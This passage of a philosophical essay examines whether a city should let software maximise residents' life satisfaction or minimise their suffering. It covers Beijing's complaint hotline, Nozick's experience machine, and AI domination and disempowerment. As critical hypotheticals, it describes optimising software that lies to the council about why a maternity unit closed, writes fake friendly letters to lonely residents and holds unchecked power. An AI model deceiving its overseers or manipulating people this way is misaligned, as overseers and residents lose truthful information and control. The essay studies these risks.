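where Sᵢ is person i's life satisfaction. Raising 1,000 people from 3 to 4 lowers D by 1,000. Raising 20,000 people from 7 to 7.1 does nothing to D, which seems reasonable if money is short. But lowering 100,000 people from 9 to 5 does nothing to D either, and few people would call that harmless.

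### The painless end of the world

Worse, D reaches its lowest possible value, zero, when nobody is left. R. N. Smart made this objection in a short 1958 article, *Negative Utilitarianism*, whose title became the usual name for the view that we should only minimise suffering. He imagined a ruler with a weapon that could kill everyone instantly and painlessly. Everyone who lives on will suffer at least a little, so using the weapon would reduce suffering, and a ruler who cared about nothing else would have a duty to use it.

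Defenders can reply that no real ruler could do this painlessly, and that a failed attempt would cause terrible suffering. This is true of human rulers, but it protects us only because they lack the ability, so it is a weaker safeguard if we give the goal to an increasingly capable AI system.

Another reply is that death harms people by frustrating their wish to live, even if they feel nothing. Counting frustrated wishes as well as pain gives the ruler a reason not to kill them. This doesn't fully solve the problem, because people who live on will have many more wishes frustrated, and a ruler could still reduce the total by preventing all future births.

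The philosopher Simon Knutsson has argued that traditional utilitarianism has the same problem. A ruler who maximised total happiness would also have to kill everyone if the ruler could replace them with enough happier beings. This is a good reply to anyone who cites Smart in favour of maximising satisfaction, but it shows only that both goals are dangerous when nothing else limits them.

Popper has the best reply to Smart, because he never offered the relief of suffering as the only principle of government. He listed it beside tolerance and the fight against tyranny, and wanted institutions to protect these principles so that nobody had to rely on the ruler's good will. Smart's argument also fails against Dolan, whose weighted WELLBYs count years of good life, so ending those years would lower the total. But both replies add something to the objective besides suffering, and an optimiser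 designed only to minimise D would not take that addition into account.

### Suffering, discontent and complaints

So far this has assumed that the city can see who is suffering. It has to separate three things that often come apart:

- Suffering is pain, distress or misery. The widows of Singur may have been in poor health without feeling any discontent about it.
- Discontent is dissatisfaction that people feel. A motorist who loses a parking space may be furious but is hardly suffering.
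- Expressed discontent is what people say or do about it. A tenant in a damp flat may be miserable and never complain, because she is afraid of her landlord.

People can also complain without much discontent, as when a lonely man rings the council every week to have someone to talk to.

Popper's argument is about suffering, but a government that can't measure suffering perfectly mostly sees complaints and protests. These can become rarer without anyone's life improving. Suppose a city receives 100 complaints and resolves 60, a rate of 60%. If officials reclassify 20 of the other 40 as enquiries and discourage 15 residents from complaining, recorded complaints fall to 65 and the resolution rate rises to 92%, although the city still resolves only 60 complaints.

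Goodhart's law applies here too, and a department can fake a low number of complaints more easily than a high satisfaction score, because it only needs people to give up rather than to give good answers.

### Beijing's 12345 hotline

Beijing has tested this kind of target on a huge scale through its 12345 hotline, which takes complaints, questions and requests at any hour. Before 2019, many of these went unresolved because offices passed them to one another. *From Buck-Passing to Rapid Response* (Li, Zeng and Liu, 2026) describes a resident who called repeatedly over two weeks in 2017 about a blocked storm drain. The local office and a city bureau each said the other was responsible, and the local office cleared the drain only after her complaint spread on social media.

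In January 2019 Beijing began a reform known as Jiesu Jiban, or swift response to public complaints. Habich-Sobiegalla, Zheng and Pluemmer follow a single call through the system in *Temporal governance and accountability costs of Beijing’s digital citizen request system*. At 10:02 one morning, a man reported rubbish dumped at a factory gate. By 10:11 the town responsible had acknowledged the case. Officials inspected the site the next day, and village staff cleared the rubbish. An official phoned the man, recorded him saying he was very satisfied, and uploaded the recording as proof, after which the hotline called him to check.

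The deadline is seven days for most cases and 24 hours for failures of water, power, gas or heating. Officials must deal with the most urgent incidents and report back within two hours.

*Performance ranking, span of control, and grassroots government responsiveness* (Zhang, Zhai and Li, 2023) reports that the hotline asks a random sample of callers three yes-or-no questions: did the government respond, did it resolve the issue, and are you satisfied with the response? The hotline averages the three percentages of yes answers into a score and ranks 333 local offices each month.

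Suppose 95% of an office's callers say that it responded, 50% that it resolved the issue and 80% that they are satisfied. Its score, the average of the three, is 75. If a polite explanation then satisfies another 15% of callers, the score rises to 80 without the office resolving any more issues. Zhang and his co-authors accept that an office can score well without solving problems, and there is a case for allowing this, because some problems are beyond an office's powers. The city can also change how much each measure counts. Habich-Sobiegalla and colleagues report that during the pandemic, speed made up 40% of the score for Covid-19 requests and the caller's satisfaction only 20%. For everyday requests, speed made up 20%.

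The rankings matter a great deal to officials. Each month the city's party secretary names the ten best and ten worst offices. One street-level party secretary had to explain a low ranking in six interviews within a week, although offices' scores often differ by only a few decimal points.

The authorities report very large improvements. *'Swift Response to Public Complaints' promotes grassroots governance* (2024), published by the city's forum on the hotline, quotes an official who said that the resolution rate had risen from 53% to 97% in six years, and the satisfaction rate from 65% to 97.3%. *Beijing’s 12345 hotline offers global lessons in people-centered governance* (2026), from the state newspaper Global Times, also cites official figures, reporting about 200 million requests since 2019 and both rates still above 97%.

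These figures come from the government whose work they measure. Like Dubai's votes, they measure satisfaction with a service among the people who used it, and they leave out anyone who has stopped calling.

Requests to the hotline rose by 12.9% in 2024, to 24.2 million, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *'Annual Report' of Beijing's 12345 Citizen Service Hotline Released* (2025). If offices had raised their rates mainly by frightening callers away, the number should have fallen. People evidently still find the hotline worth ringing, though the total includes simple questions as well as complaints, and the rise doesn't rule out pressure on particular callers.

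Researchers have also found signs of real improvement. Li and colleagues interviewed 42 people, mostly officials, and spent more than 60 hours watching the system at work. They report that the average time to resolve a complaint fell from over 20 days to under five by the end of 2022. Among complaints that needed several agencies, the share resolved by joint action rose from 42% in 2017 to 78% in 2022. The joint-action figures come from the municipality, and the researchers had privileged access through their own institution, so the study is not an outside audit.

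Their explanation of the change is convincing, though. A software system now assigns a difficult case to every agency involved, and if one agency delays, all their scores fall. Before 2019, the director of a street office could only have asked a bureau to hurry. At one meeting under the new system, a director put a live dashboard on the screen and told a bureau chief, in front of the district's leaders, that the bureau's missing report was lowering the street office's score.

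Some offices began looking for problems before anyone called to complain. In June 2019, one district inspected air conditioners for dripping water so that it would get fewer calls in July. Preventing problems is the best way to reduce complaints, but the same incentive could also lead offices to reduce them in the worst way.

Zhang and his co-authors found that from February 2019 to December 2020, low-ranked offices tended to improve the next month and high-ranked ones tended to decline. They suggest that offices near the bottom work harder to avoid punishment. Chance probably contributes too, because an office with an unlucky month will usually do better in the next one even if nobody works harder.

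### What the ranking costs

Li and colleagues warn that the targets encourage officials to close a case within seven days with a quick fix that leaves the cause in place. They don't estimate how often this happens. They also describe a failure that local offices could not have prevented. In late 2022, residents flooded the hotline with grievances about lockdowns and access to medical care, but street offices, which can fix local problems such as drains, could not change national Covid policy.

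Some complaints are unwelcome because they challenge a policy. Habich-Sobiegalla and colleagues found that officials described certain requests as "unreasonable", including objections to school admissions decisions and to the demolition of illegal buildings, many of which house migrants. The city also sends its leaders a daily list of the ten areas with the most requests. An official from one such area had to attend meetings with three party bodies. This gives officials a reason to want fewer calls, even if there are just as many problems. Local officials can also find out who a caller is, which may make some people hesitate before giving a bad rating.

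Two researchers at Renmin University, writing for the state broadcaster CGTN, argue that the rankings prevent departments from relying on "symbolic compliance". They note that since 2021 the city has used complaint data to tackle more than 70 recurring problems. This is an advantage of counting complaints, because a pattern in thousands of calls can reveal a bad policy that no single repair would fix. But their claim about compliance is too strong, since an office can raise its satisfaction rate without resolving anything.

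The system is also becoming more automated. According to China Daily, the centre has tested a robot that rings callers to ask whether they got a response, whether their problem was resolved and whether they are satisfied. The city plans an AI agent for the hotline and an "urban sentiment index". If all of this works, software will take complaints, decide who must deal with them and ask callers whether they are satisfied, though people will still have to do the repairs.

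Hotline operators in some other cities have had little power to help callers. In Sixth Tone's *When China’s Fix-Everything Hotline Breaks Down*, a researcher describes call centres he studied in two northern cities between 2015 and 2017. Operators could pass on complaints but not decide anything, and one said that their role was "to take flack on the government's behalf". One city had outsourced much of the work to a telecommunications company, which trained its staff to let callers "hear you smile". This made calls more pleasant but put operators one step further from anyone who could help.

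Yinchuan, in the north-west, went further and had operators record callers' emotions. Sixth Tone's *Chinese City Records, Analyzes Citizens’ Emotions* reports 81,124 "mild" calls in just over three months, 5,864 "gloomy", 4,885 "irritated" and 541 "out of control". A supervisor took the high share of mild calls as a sign that people were satisfied with the hotline. The call centre wanted to give the angriest callers more attention. This may prevent violence, but someone who calmly reports a serious problem may then wait longer than someone who shouts about a minor one.

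### Answered but not resolved

Online petitions, a separate channel from the hotline, provide the clearest evidence of officials answering complaints without dealing with them. *Mechanical Responsiveness* (Hu, Gong and Zhao, *The China Quarterly*, 2025) examines 861 petitions that one district of a large, unnamed Chinese city published between 2022 and 2024, and draws on interviews with 28 petition officials and 22 petitioners. The district counted 91% of cases as completed in a year, but resolved only 32.4% of environmental complaints, the most common kind.

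One official explained that "completion rate is not the same as resolution rate". A case is complete once the office has told the petitioner the outcome, whatever it is. When residents asked the government to remove chemical plants that gave off toxic gas, the reply was about a suspended housing project and thanked them for their understanding.

Hu and colleagues call this mechanical responsiveness, meaning that officials produce whatever their superiors check and treat the petitioner's problem as secondary. The district disciplined officials who missed the seven-day deadline but cared much less about what their replies contained. One new staff member helped 130 migrant workers recover unpaid wages, then got into trouble because one of them complained about her attitude, and she concluded that it was safer to be cold and neutral.

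The number of people who petitioned authorities above the district rose even as the district's response rate improved. This suggests that some people were still discontented and had taken their complaints elsewhere. The true record may be worse than the published one, because the district kept sensitive cases off its website.

Beijing's hotline may work differently. The petition office could only ask other departments to cooperate, whereas the agency that runs the Beijing hotline can affect officials' chances of promotion. Both systems reward speed and punish lapses, so mechanical replies are worth looking for in Beijing, but the 32.4% figure covers only one district's petitions.

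Other research on petitions is more encouraging. *How institutionalized feedback works* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) analysed 238,835 messages on a national petition site and another 793,119 from Wuhan. Officials gave more concrete replies to complaints than to other messages, even when the complaints posed no direct threat to stability. But willingness to respond may not be enough. *Engagement without Resolution* (Huan He, 2025) describes a district of another large city where street-level officials had to answer for complaints that only more powerful departments could resolve. Harsher punishment would have made these officials reply more without giving them the power to fix the problems.

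### Fewer protests, or less to protest about?

A government can also reduce expressed discontent by making it risky or difficult to complain. *AI-tocracy* (2023), by Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, studies one way of doing this. It combines 9,267 reports of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with records of almost three million government contracts. After unrest in an area, the local authorities bought more facial-recognition AI.

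The economists then tested whether the technology reduced unrest. They used variation in the weather, which affects how easily people can gather, because many protests die down anyway and a simple comparison of protests before and after a purchase would be misleading. Where authorities had bought more of the technology, the same weather conditions led to less unrest. This is fairly good evidence that facial recognition suppresses protest, but it doesn't show that people had less to protest about, and a program that counted protests would record a success whether or not they did.

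To study censorship, Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts (2013) collected posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese social media sites before censors could reach them, then checked which had disappeared. Censors had removed about 13% of the roughly 3.7 million posts they analysed, which covered 85 topics from the first half of 2011. Censors were no more likely to remove posts that criticised the government than other posts, but they were much more likely to remove posts connected with protests and other collective action, even if those posts supported the government.

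In a follow-up experiment published in 2014, the same researchers wrote their own posts, submitted them at random to 100 sites, and found the same pattern. Censorship has tightened since, so the results may not describe China today. But at that time the censors were clearly not trying to minimise criticism. One likely reason is that leaders can learn from a complaint about a corrupt mayor, while a crowd outside his office threatens them. A program told to minimise complaints would have deleted both kinds of post, and leaders would have lost the information.

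### What discontent is for

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman explained why that information matters. When a company or a public service gets worse, people can leave, which he called exit, or complain, which he called voice. Managers learn from both that something is wrong. If people can do neither, managers may not find out until the damage is serious.

The two signals can also interfere with each other. Hirschman noticed that Nigeria's railways stayed bad even though lorries competed with them for freight. The customers who cared most about good service would have complained the loudest, but they were also the first to switch to lorries. The railway could survive losing them because it had public funding.

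An automated city could make the same mistake. Suppose 50 residents of a district know enough about water pipes to notice that the pressure is dropping. Their complaints raise the district's count, and the cheapest way to lower it is to give them a discount or help them move. The count falls, but the pipes keep failing and nobody who understands them is complaining. A manager who wanted working pipes would want to keep hearing those complaints.

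In *Utilitarianism*, John Stuart Mill wrote that it is "better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied". People with greater abilities need more to make them happy and see more clearly what is missing from their lives, but Mill believed that hardly any would give up those abilities to be more content. His evidence was that people who know both kinds of life prefer the more demanding one. Critics object that Socrates may not know what it is like to be a contented fool, so he isn't an impartial judge. Even so, few parents would want a school to make their children less curious to make them easier to please.

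In *Considerations on Representative Government*, Mill also argued that improvement in human affairs comes from people who are not content with things as they are. The women in the Indian village that Nussbaum described are an example, because their new discontent was a step towards getting clean water.

Hirschman's and Mill's arguments support protecting dissatisfaction and the freedom to express it, but they don't justify withholding pain relief. A government should not leave people in misery on the grounds that misery might make them political. Severe suffering often leaves people too exhausted to complain.

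### Does the goal fail in principle?

Suppose the city again has a perfect gauge, but this one measures suffering instead of satisfaction. It would fix most of the problems with counting complaints, because they come from using expressed discontent as a proxy for suffering. A polite phone call would not lower the score if the flat stayed damp, and facial recognition would not lower it by keeping people at home.

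A perfect gauge of felt discontent would miss suffering that people have learned to accept, and it would count the village women's new anger as a loss. The program could still lower the score by persuading people to expect less.

Smart's objection would remain even if the gauge measured suffering perfectly. A government or AI system that aimed only to minimise suffering would have no reason to keep anyone alive, so minimising suffering fails in principle as a sole goal. It is still defensible as one priority among several, which is how Popper meant it, and in that role it has advantages over maximising satisfaction, because severe misery is easier to detect and agree about.

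Until discontent can be measured directly, a city that prioritises minimising it should not reward its offices for a low number of complaints. It could send interviewers to a random sample of homes, including those of people who have never called the hotline, and check whether the drains work. If complaints fall and the interviewers also find less misery, the city has probably helped. If they find as much misery as before, it should find out why people have stopped calling.

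## Would it be right even if the measure were perfect?

Suppose the city has met all the earlier objections. It measures each resident's life satisfaction exactly, everyone accepts its formula for combining the measurements as fair, and its software never satisfies people by changing what they want. Every evening the software adopts the policy that scores best. The residents may still lack something that satisfaction doesn't include, and even if they don't, the software may have no right to govern them.

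### A contented life in a tank

In *The Experience Machine*, Nozick (1974) imagines a device that could give us any experience we wanted. We would float in a tank with electrodes attached to our brains, believing that we were writing a great novel or making a friend. Other people could plug in too, so nobody would need us outside. Nozick expects us to refuse to plug in for life. He argues that we want to do things, not just feel as if we were doing them. We also want to be a certain kind of person, and someone in a tank is neither brave nor kind. Finally, we want contact with a reality that people didn't make.

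He is mainly arguing against the theory that only pleasure matters, but the example also counts against the theory that welfare is life satisfaction. A woman in the tank who believes she has written a great novel might sincerely rate her life at 10, and a perfect gauge would record the same score. If her life is missing something, welfare must include more than satisfaction.

A government could do something similar without a tank. Suppose the software finds that 1,000 lonely residents would rate their lives two points higher if they had a friend to write to, so it writes to them itself under invented names, and nobody ever finds out. The gain is 2,000 WELLBYs a year, worth £26 million at the British Treasury's central value. The software hasn't changed what these residents want, because they wanted friends all along, but they still don't have any. In a later version of his argument, from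 1989, Nozick describes a person whose friends only pretend to admire his work and whose children secretly detest him, a life few parents would want for a child, however good it felt.

Someone who thinks welfare depends only on how life feels can reply that we reject the machine because of what psychologists call status quo bias, an unreasonable preference for things as they are. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, gave Nozick's choice to 79 first-year students, and 66 of them chose reality. But in 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard had told 24 students that they were already in a machine and asked whether they wanted to leave, and only 3 did.

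That result is weaker than it looks, because those 24 students also read that their real life was in a maximum-security prison. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* gives the 13% figure without mentioning the prison. In a neutral version that stressed how different reality would be, 59% preferred to stay in the machine, and the philosopher Basil Smith later found that 71% did in a more varied group in two countries. Smith also pointed out that people who leave the machine lose everyone they know. Wanting to stay for their sake isn't obviously a bias, and it doesn't suggest that people care only about pleasure.

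Weijers tried to remove status quo bias by asking about a stranger called Boris, who had spent half his life in a machine and had enjoyed himself most there. 55% thought he should choose the machine. Support for reality was about 40 percentage points lower than in Nozick's version, but removing that bias accounted for only about 12 of them. The rest came from asking people to choose for someone else and from cutting distracting details. Weijers concludes that the improved version is not strong evidence for or against the view that only experiences matter.

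Other philosophers avoid the problem by comparing two lives that feel exactly alike, one real and one in a machine, so nobody has to leave anything behind. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, more than 90% of participants in one such study preferred the real life, but they couldn't answer that the two were equally good. The philosophers Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer add that the real novelist does some good for other people, so we may be admiring her for that rather than judging that her life goes better for her.

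De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn’t Matter*, also points to virtual worlds such as Second Life, where people find meaning in simulated experiences. But these users know that the world is virtual, and many of the people they meet there are real. The residents with invented pen friends believe that those friends are real.

The experiments have weakened Nozick's argument without showing that satisfaction is all that matters. A utilitarian can also accept his conclusion and tell the software to count real friendship as well as contentment. This would stop the letters, but the software would still be in charge. Nozick also imagines machines that would turn us into whoever we wished to be, or produce any result in the world that we could have produced ourselves. He is most disturbed by "their living of our lives for us", and a better list of what makes life go well would not answer that objection.

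### Rights and the right to decide

Rights limit what anyone may do to a person for the sake of other people's welfare. Legitimacy, a government's right to rule, is about who may decide. An elected council that jails an innocent man is legitimate, but it violates his rights. Software that took over a city without asking its residents could respect everyone's property, privacy and freedom of speech and still be illegitimate.

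Rights are the easier of the two to build into a program. Suppose a riot will kill five people unless the police jail an innocent man. A program that loses points for each violation of rights would jail him, because five killings are worse than one false conviction. Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* that rights are constraints on how we pursue our goals rather than one more goal to pursue. A program with a rule against punishing the innocent would leave the man alone whatever the score. The usual justification for such a rule is the separateness of persons.

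Utilitarians have traditionally defended rights by arguing that officials judge exceptions badly, so fixed rules produce more welfare in the long run. This argument is persuasive for human officials, but a perfect measure and reliable forecasts would undermine it, because the software could identify which exceptions were worth making. A utilitarian could still argue that people would live in fear if they knew the city made exceptions, but that is only a reason for the software not to make them openly.

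### Fathers and guardians

Immanuel Kant made the classic argument against benevolent rule in an essay of 1793. He described a government that treats its subjects as a father treats young children who can't tell what is good for them. The subjects have to wait for the ruler to judge how they ought to be happy, and only his kindness makes him want them to be happy at all. Kant called this the greatest despotism imaginable, though he didn't claim that such a ruler would make people miserable.

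Supporters of life satisfaction can answer part of this objection, because their software measures how happy people are without prescribing how they should be happy. But the residents still depend on the software to act in their interest. They supply information without making decisions, and reporting how happy they are doesn't mean they consent to what the software does in response.

Alexis de Tocqueville thought that democracies could drift into something similar. In the second volume of *Democracy in America* (1840), he described a vast power that secures people's enjoyments and watches over their fate, and called it "absolute, minute, regular, provident, and mild". It would resemble a father's authority if it prepared people for adulthood, but it tries to keep them children. It seldom forces anyone to act, but people gradually stop acting for themselves. Tocqueville didn't think elections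 would be enough to prevent this, because people who obey in everything else lose the judgement they need to choose their rulers well.

John Stuart Mill, who admired Tocqueville's book, showed how a utilitarian can agree with much of this. In *Considerations on Representative Government* he attacked the old saying that a good despot would be the best ruler. He thought people living under one would become passive, in their minds as well as in politics. If that makes their lives worse, a utilitarian should count that against despotism.

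But the people in Tocqueville's picture are content, so the city's gauge would not detect the loss. Mill's answer requires a theory of welfare in which using one's abilities is good in itself. It also depends on the prediction that people will become less active, which may be wrong. People who no longer have to argue about bus routes might put the time into choirs, businesses and trade unions, and become more active than before.

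The software would also limit what people could find out about themselves. New surroundings bring out preferences that people didn't know they had, as Perry (2023) argues in *Benevolent AI Is a Bad Idea*, and the software would decide which new surroundings people encountered.

### A kind master

Kant and Tocqueville were writing about human rulers. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies a similar argument to superintelligent AI. He begins with a remark made in 1970 by Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, who said that if we were lucky, computers might keep us as pets. Some researchers respond by trying to make sure that the owner would be kind. Sparrow thinks this misses the point. He relies on the republican theory of freedom developed by the philosopher Philip Pettit, according to which people are unfree if someone has unchecked power over them, even if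 that person never uses it. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Someone dominates us if they can interfere in our choices on an arbitrary basis.
2. Power over us is arbitrary unless we can effectively contest how its holder uses it and, in the last resort, overthrow them.
3. We could do neither to a superintelligent AI, because it would outwit us.
4. So a superintelligent AI would dominate us, however well it treated us.
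5. People are not free while someone dominates them.
6. So we would not be free under a superintelligent AI, even a friendly one.

Under Pettit's test, people are free in this sense if they can look each other in the eye without fear or flattery. Sparrow expects that people living under a superintelligence would try to please it, as pets please their owners, in case it turned against them.

Many people would deny the fifth step. On a more familiar view of freedom, we are free as long as nobody actually stops us, so a ruler who never interferes doesn't reduce our freedom. This view seems too simple, because an employee who laughs at all her boss's jokes because he could sack her has lost some freedom, even if he has never sacked anyone.

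A utilitarian might instead accept the whole argument but deny that freedom of this kind is worth what we would give up for it. Sparrow himself accepts that in some circumstances we should agree to become an AI's pet. If the alternative were a plague that would kill half of humanity, most people would probably agree to it.

Someone could also deny the third step by proposing an AI designed never to want to act against our interests. Sparrow replies that such an AI would still dominate us if it could harm us whenever it chose, and that we would be free only if its design made harming us impossible. He doubts that anyone could impose such limits on a superintelligence, and points out that making its goals permanent would also make permanent any mistake in its idea of our interests.

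The third step is much easier to deny for the imaginary city's software, which isn't superintelligent and which the council can overrule or switch off. But the original proposal was to do whatever scores best. If the council rejects a policy worth 10,000 WELLBYs because residents dislike being governed that way, it is no longer following the score. This answer to Sparrow keeps the residents free by making the software's recommendations advisory.

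Automation can also reduce domination. *Artificial intelligence, rationalization, and the limits of control in the public sector* (Mökander and Schroeder, 2024) discusses an argument by Sparks and Jayaram that software frees people from the whims of individual officials. A housing clerk with some discretion can make an applicant wait because he dislikes her tone, while a program that applies fixed rules can't. Mökander and Schroeder agree that this is a good reason to support automation, much as it is a reason to support the rule of law.

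The argument works best for software that applies a legislature's rules. The city's software makes new rules every evening, so although the applicant no longer has to please the clerk, she can't be sure she will qualify tomorrow. Mökander and Schroeder also warn that officials' inconsistency has softened the law's effects, and that people might dislike their own laws if a machine enforced them perfectly.

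### What the rulers keep to themselves

A council can't sensibly overrule software unless it knows what the software is doing and why. The software may score better on its objective by hiding this from the council.

In the 1980s the philosopher Bernard Williams criticised what he called Government House utilitarianism, after the official residences of British colonial governors. He had in mind the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who argued that it can be right to do secretly what would be wrong to do openly, and that utilitarians should keep this opinion fairly quiet. For example, a broken promise does less damage to people's trust in promises if nobody hears about it. Williams objected that this divides society into an elite who know the real reasons for what happens and everyone else, who is managed by them.

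Suppose the best policy is to close a small maternity unit, but 500,000 residents would each lose 0.02 points of satisfaction for a year if they learned that a formula had chosen it. The software could avoid that loss of 10,000 WELLBYs by falsely blaming a leaking roof. If discovery of the lie would lead to a loss of 100,000 WELLBYs, lying has the better expected score whenever the chance of discovery is below 10%. Utilitarians can fairly say that governments' lies tend to come out, so honesty is usually the better policy. But the software would calculate the odds each time, and a perfect measure would only make the calculation more accurate.

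Robert Goodin adopted Williams's label and defended it in *Utilitarianism as a Public Philosophy* (1995). He argues that utilitarianism is a much better guide for public officials than for private life. A mother who cared no more about her own child than about a stranger's would seem cold, but a housing minister who gave flats to his own children first would be corrupt. Officials also know more about averages and totals than about particular people, so they have to govern through general rules. People can plan their lives around those rules only if the government announces them, so Goodin's utilitarian government would be fairly open.

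This is a convincing defence of an ordinary ministry that works from a census. It fits the imaginary city less well, because a gauge that reads every resident removes the ignorance that made general rules necessary. People would still need to know the rules to plan, which would give the software a reason to publish clinic hours, but not the real reason for closing the maternity unit.

### If democracy is only a means

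Some philosophers think that only its results justify democracy. Richard Arneson, who defends this instrumentalist view, points out that a vote is a small share of power over other people. He holds that nobody has a basic right to such power, and that a political system deserves support only if it produces better outcomes than the alternatives. On his view, if another system reliably did better, it ought to replace democracy.

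Democracy has a good record by this standard. Amartya Sen observed that no substantial famine has occurred in a functioning democracy with a free press. Reporters reveal that people are hungry, and elections give politicians a reason to feed them. But in the imaginary city, the gauge would provide that information and the software's objective would direct it to respond. An instrumentalist therefore has the least reason to keep elections in this case. Majorities have also persecuted minorities often enough that we can't assume voters would treat people better than the software would.

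The philosopher David Estlund replies that being right doesn't make someone the boss. A dinner guest may know better than anyone else there how the hosts should spend their money, but this doesn't entitle him to spend it. Instrumentalists can answer that we accept rule by experts, since unelected judges and central bankers make important decisions. But legislatures usually create these posts and can change their powers, so the examples support using software that the council can overrule rather than replacing the council.

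A further reply, about equality, is that the software gives everyone's satisfaction the same weight but gives no weight to their opinions about what the city ought to do. Suppose a resident believes that the city should take in refugees, although she expects the extra crowding to make her slightly less content. She would vote to admit them in a referendum, but the software would count her lower satisfaction against admitting them, even if it measured that satisfaction perfectly.

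The residents could vote to hand power to the software, which would give it a kind of authority it lacked before. Their vote is a more convincing source of authority if they can later take the power back. A permanent transfer would also bind their children, who never had a vote.

### A tax system that adjusts itself

Mökander and Schroeder imagine a democracy that chooses the goal and leaves the rest to a machine. Almost everyone in the country agrees that economic inequality should fall. Policymakers write a formula for inequality, choose which taxes and exemptions the AI system may change, and give it data on people's incomes, wealth and behaviour. Unlike the AI Economist, which used simulated workers, the system then tries out different taxes on real people, observes what they do, and keeps adjusting.

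Mökander and Schroeder see this as the latest stage of what the German sociologist Max Weber called rationalisation, in which states replace custom and personal judgement with calculation. Weber thought that bureaucracy treated people more equally but could trap them in an "iron cage" of rules. The tax system would confine them further. It would pursue equality at the expense of other things people value, such as control over what they earn. It would treat citizens as experimental subjects and turn a tax they pay partly out of a sense of duty to each other into a tool for steering them. By learning how to shape their attitudes, it would begin to determine society's goals as well as the means of reaching them. Mökander and Schroeder argue that making the system fair and transparent wouldn't remove these tensions, because they arise even when it works as intended.

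They also see a benefit for democracy. Few citizens understand the details of a tax code, but most can argue about how equal their society should be. Politicians can usually avoid giving a precise answer, but somebody has to write down a precise goal for a machine, and the public can then debate it.

The city would have to make similar choices. Residents could all support "maximise satisfaction" and still disagree about whether to choose policy P, which helped one citizen a great deal, or policy Q, which was better for the other two. If the city had to publish the weight it gave each person, residents could see the decision and object. Sidgwick's secret utilitarians couldn't operate in such a city. But publication only helps if it covers the whole formula and residents can change the formula after they see the results.

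### Trust without control

Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, tested how people in Britain feel about handing decisions to AI. They analysed answers from 1,198 people, who each read three short descriptions of how the state handles taxes, welfare benefits and bail. Officials did the work in some versions and an AI system did it in others, where the text described advantages such as greater efficiency.

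Compared with the versions about officials, the favourable descriptions of AI raised average trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71 (0.36 standard deviations). But they also strengthened people's sense that they were losing control over government decisions, by 0.36 points on a seven-point scale (0.25 standard deviations).

Other versions described the same benefits but added a warning that the state might come to depend on AI, that people might be unable to challenge its decisions, or that nobody could see how it reached them. Participants' sense of losing control rose from 4.14 to about 5.4, and trust fell below the level for human officials. Between 66% and 71% of these participants wanted the state to use less AI.

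The participants had only read a few paragraphs about such a system and had not lived with it for years. One of the two questions about trust asked whether the government makes "quick and good decisions", so a text about efficiency was likely to raise the scores. Still, the results suggest a government that cared only about approval would advertise the benefits of AI and keep quiet about the risks.

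A feeling of control is also a poor substitute for control. If residents are happier when they feel consulted, the city's software might schedule public meetings and then disregard their conclusions. The gauge would correctly record a rise in satisfaction, but the residents would only believe they had influence, just as a person in Nozick's tank only believes he is doing the things he experiences.

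### When the state no longer needs its citizens

All of this assumes that the system keeps trying to make people content. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) questions whether a state would still do so once AI had taken over most of the work.

They argue that states serve their citizens partly because states depend on them. Citizens pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars. A state that wants skilled workers has a reason to build schools, and one that needs volunteers or willing taxpayers has a reason to give people a say. Even a dictator needs police officers and soldiers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI systems did these jobs and generated most of the tax revenue, the state would lose much less by neglecting or mistreating people.

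Suppose the city raises £1 billion a year, including £700 million from taxes on residents' wages. If the residents all went on strike, the city would soon run out of money. If automated companies later provided £950 million, the same strike would cost the city at most £50 million. The measure would still show exactly how angry the residents were, but the people who controlled the software would have less to lose by changing its objective.

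Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that live mainly on oil revenue, which often depend less on their citizens and give them less say. They expect the change to be hard to notice at first. Crime might fall and public services improve, and elections might continue while politicians relied on AI systems to draft and interpret the laws. Later, governments could use AI to predict and prevent protests, making it harder for people to resist if services got worse.

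The argument is plausible, but voting by itself may achieve more than the argument implies. Retired people do little paid work, yet many governments treat them generously because they vote. But most workers expect to retire one day and want good pensions, so even these governments are serving people whose work they need. Norway is a better counterexample to the comparison with oil states, since it has earned enormous sums from oil and gas and remains a democracy. However, it had strong democratic institutions before it found the oil. This suggests that the city's residents should secure the power to change the software's objective while the city still depends on their work, because afterwards they would have much less to bargain with.

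## What else could an automated government aim at, or be held to?

Residents who keep the power to change the software's objective have to decide what to replace it with. Any replacement has to pass the four tests that life satisfaction had trouble with: whether anyone can measure it, how to combine it across people, whether the software could meet it by manipulating the score or changing the residents, and who has authority over it. Some proposals improve the score or replace it with a different quantity. Others make the software optimise less strongly or give it a smaller job.

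### A score that multiplies

Kandasamy (2026), in *The Human Utility Factor*, proposes a welfare score for deciding how much work a country should automate:

HUF = A × W × E.

Agency (A) depends on how much of the time freed by automation is usable, how many people have work, and whether that work pays a living wage. Wellbeing (W) is calculated from the hours people have for family and rest. Economic stability (E) rises with output and employment and falls with inequality.

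If a government added the three factors together, enough wellbeing could make up for a total loss of agency. Multiplying them prevents this, because the score is zero if any factor is zero. For example, a population with endless leisure but no work would score zero.

A high factor can compensate for a low one in Kandasamy's score unless the low one is zero, although Kandasamy claims that multiplying the factors prevents this. The paper's middle case is modelled on Canada. If machines took over 20 of the 40 hours in a working week there, and people got 70% of the freed time, split evenly between family and rest, then by the paper's formulas agency would fall from 0.95 to 0.72 and wellbeing would rise from 1 to 1.94. Stability would barely change, so the score would rise from 0.9 to about 1.4. A program maximising the score would halve people's agency if that more than doubled their wellbeing.

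Something similar happened in Kandasamy's simulations, where learning agents played the government, industry and population of a country resembling the United States, with the score as their reward. They automated 30 to 40 hours of the working week. Wellbeing at least doubled, but agency fell to about 0.7 because wages dropped below the living wage, leaving workers with too little money to enjoy their free time.

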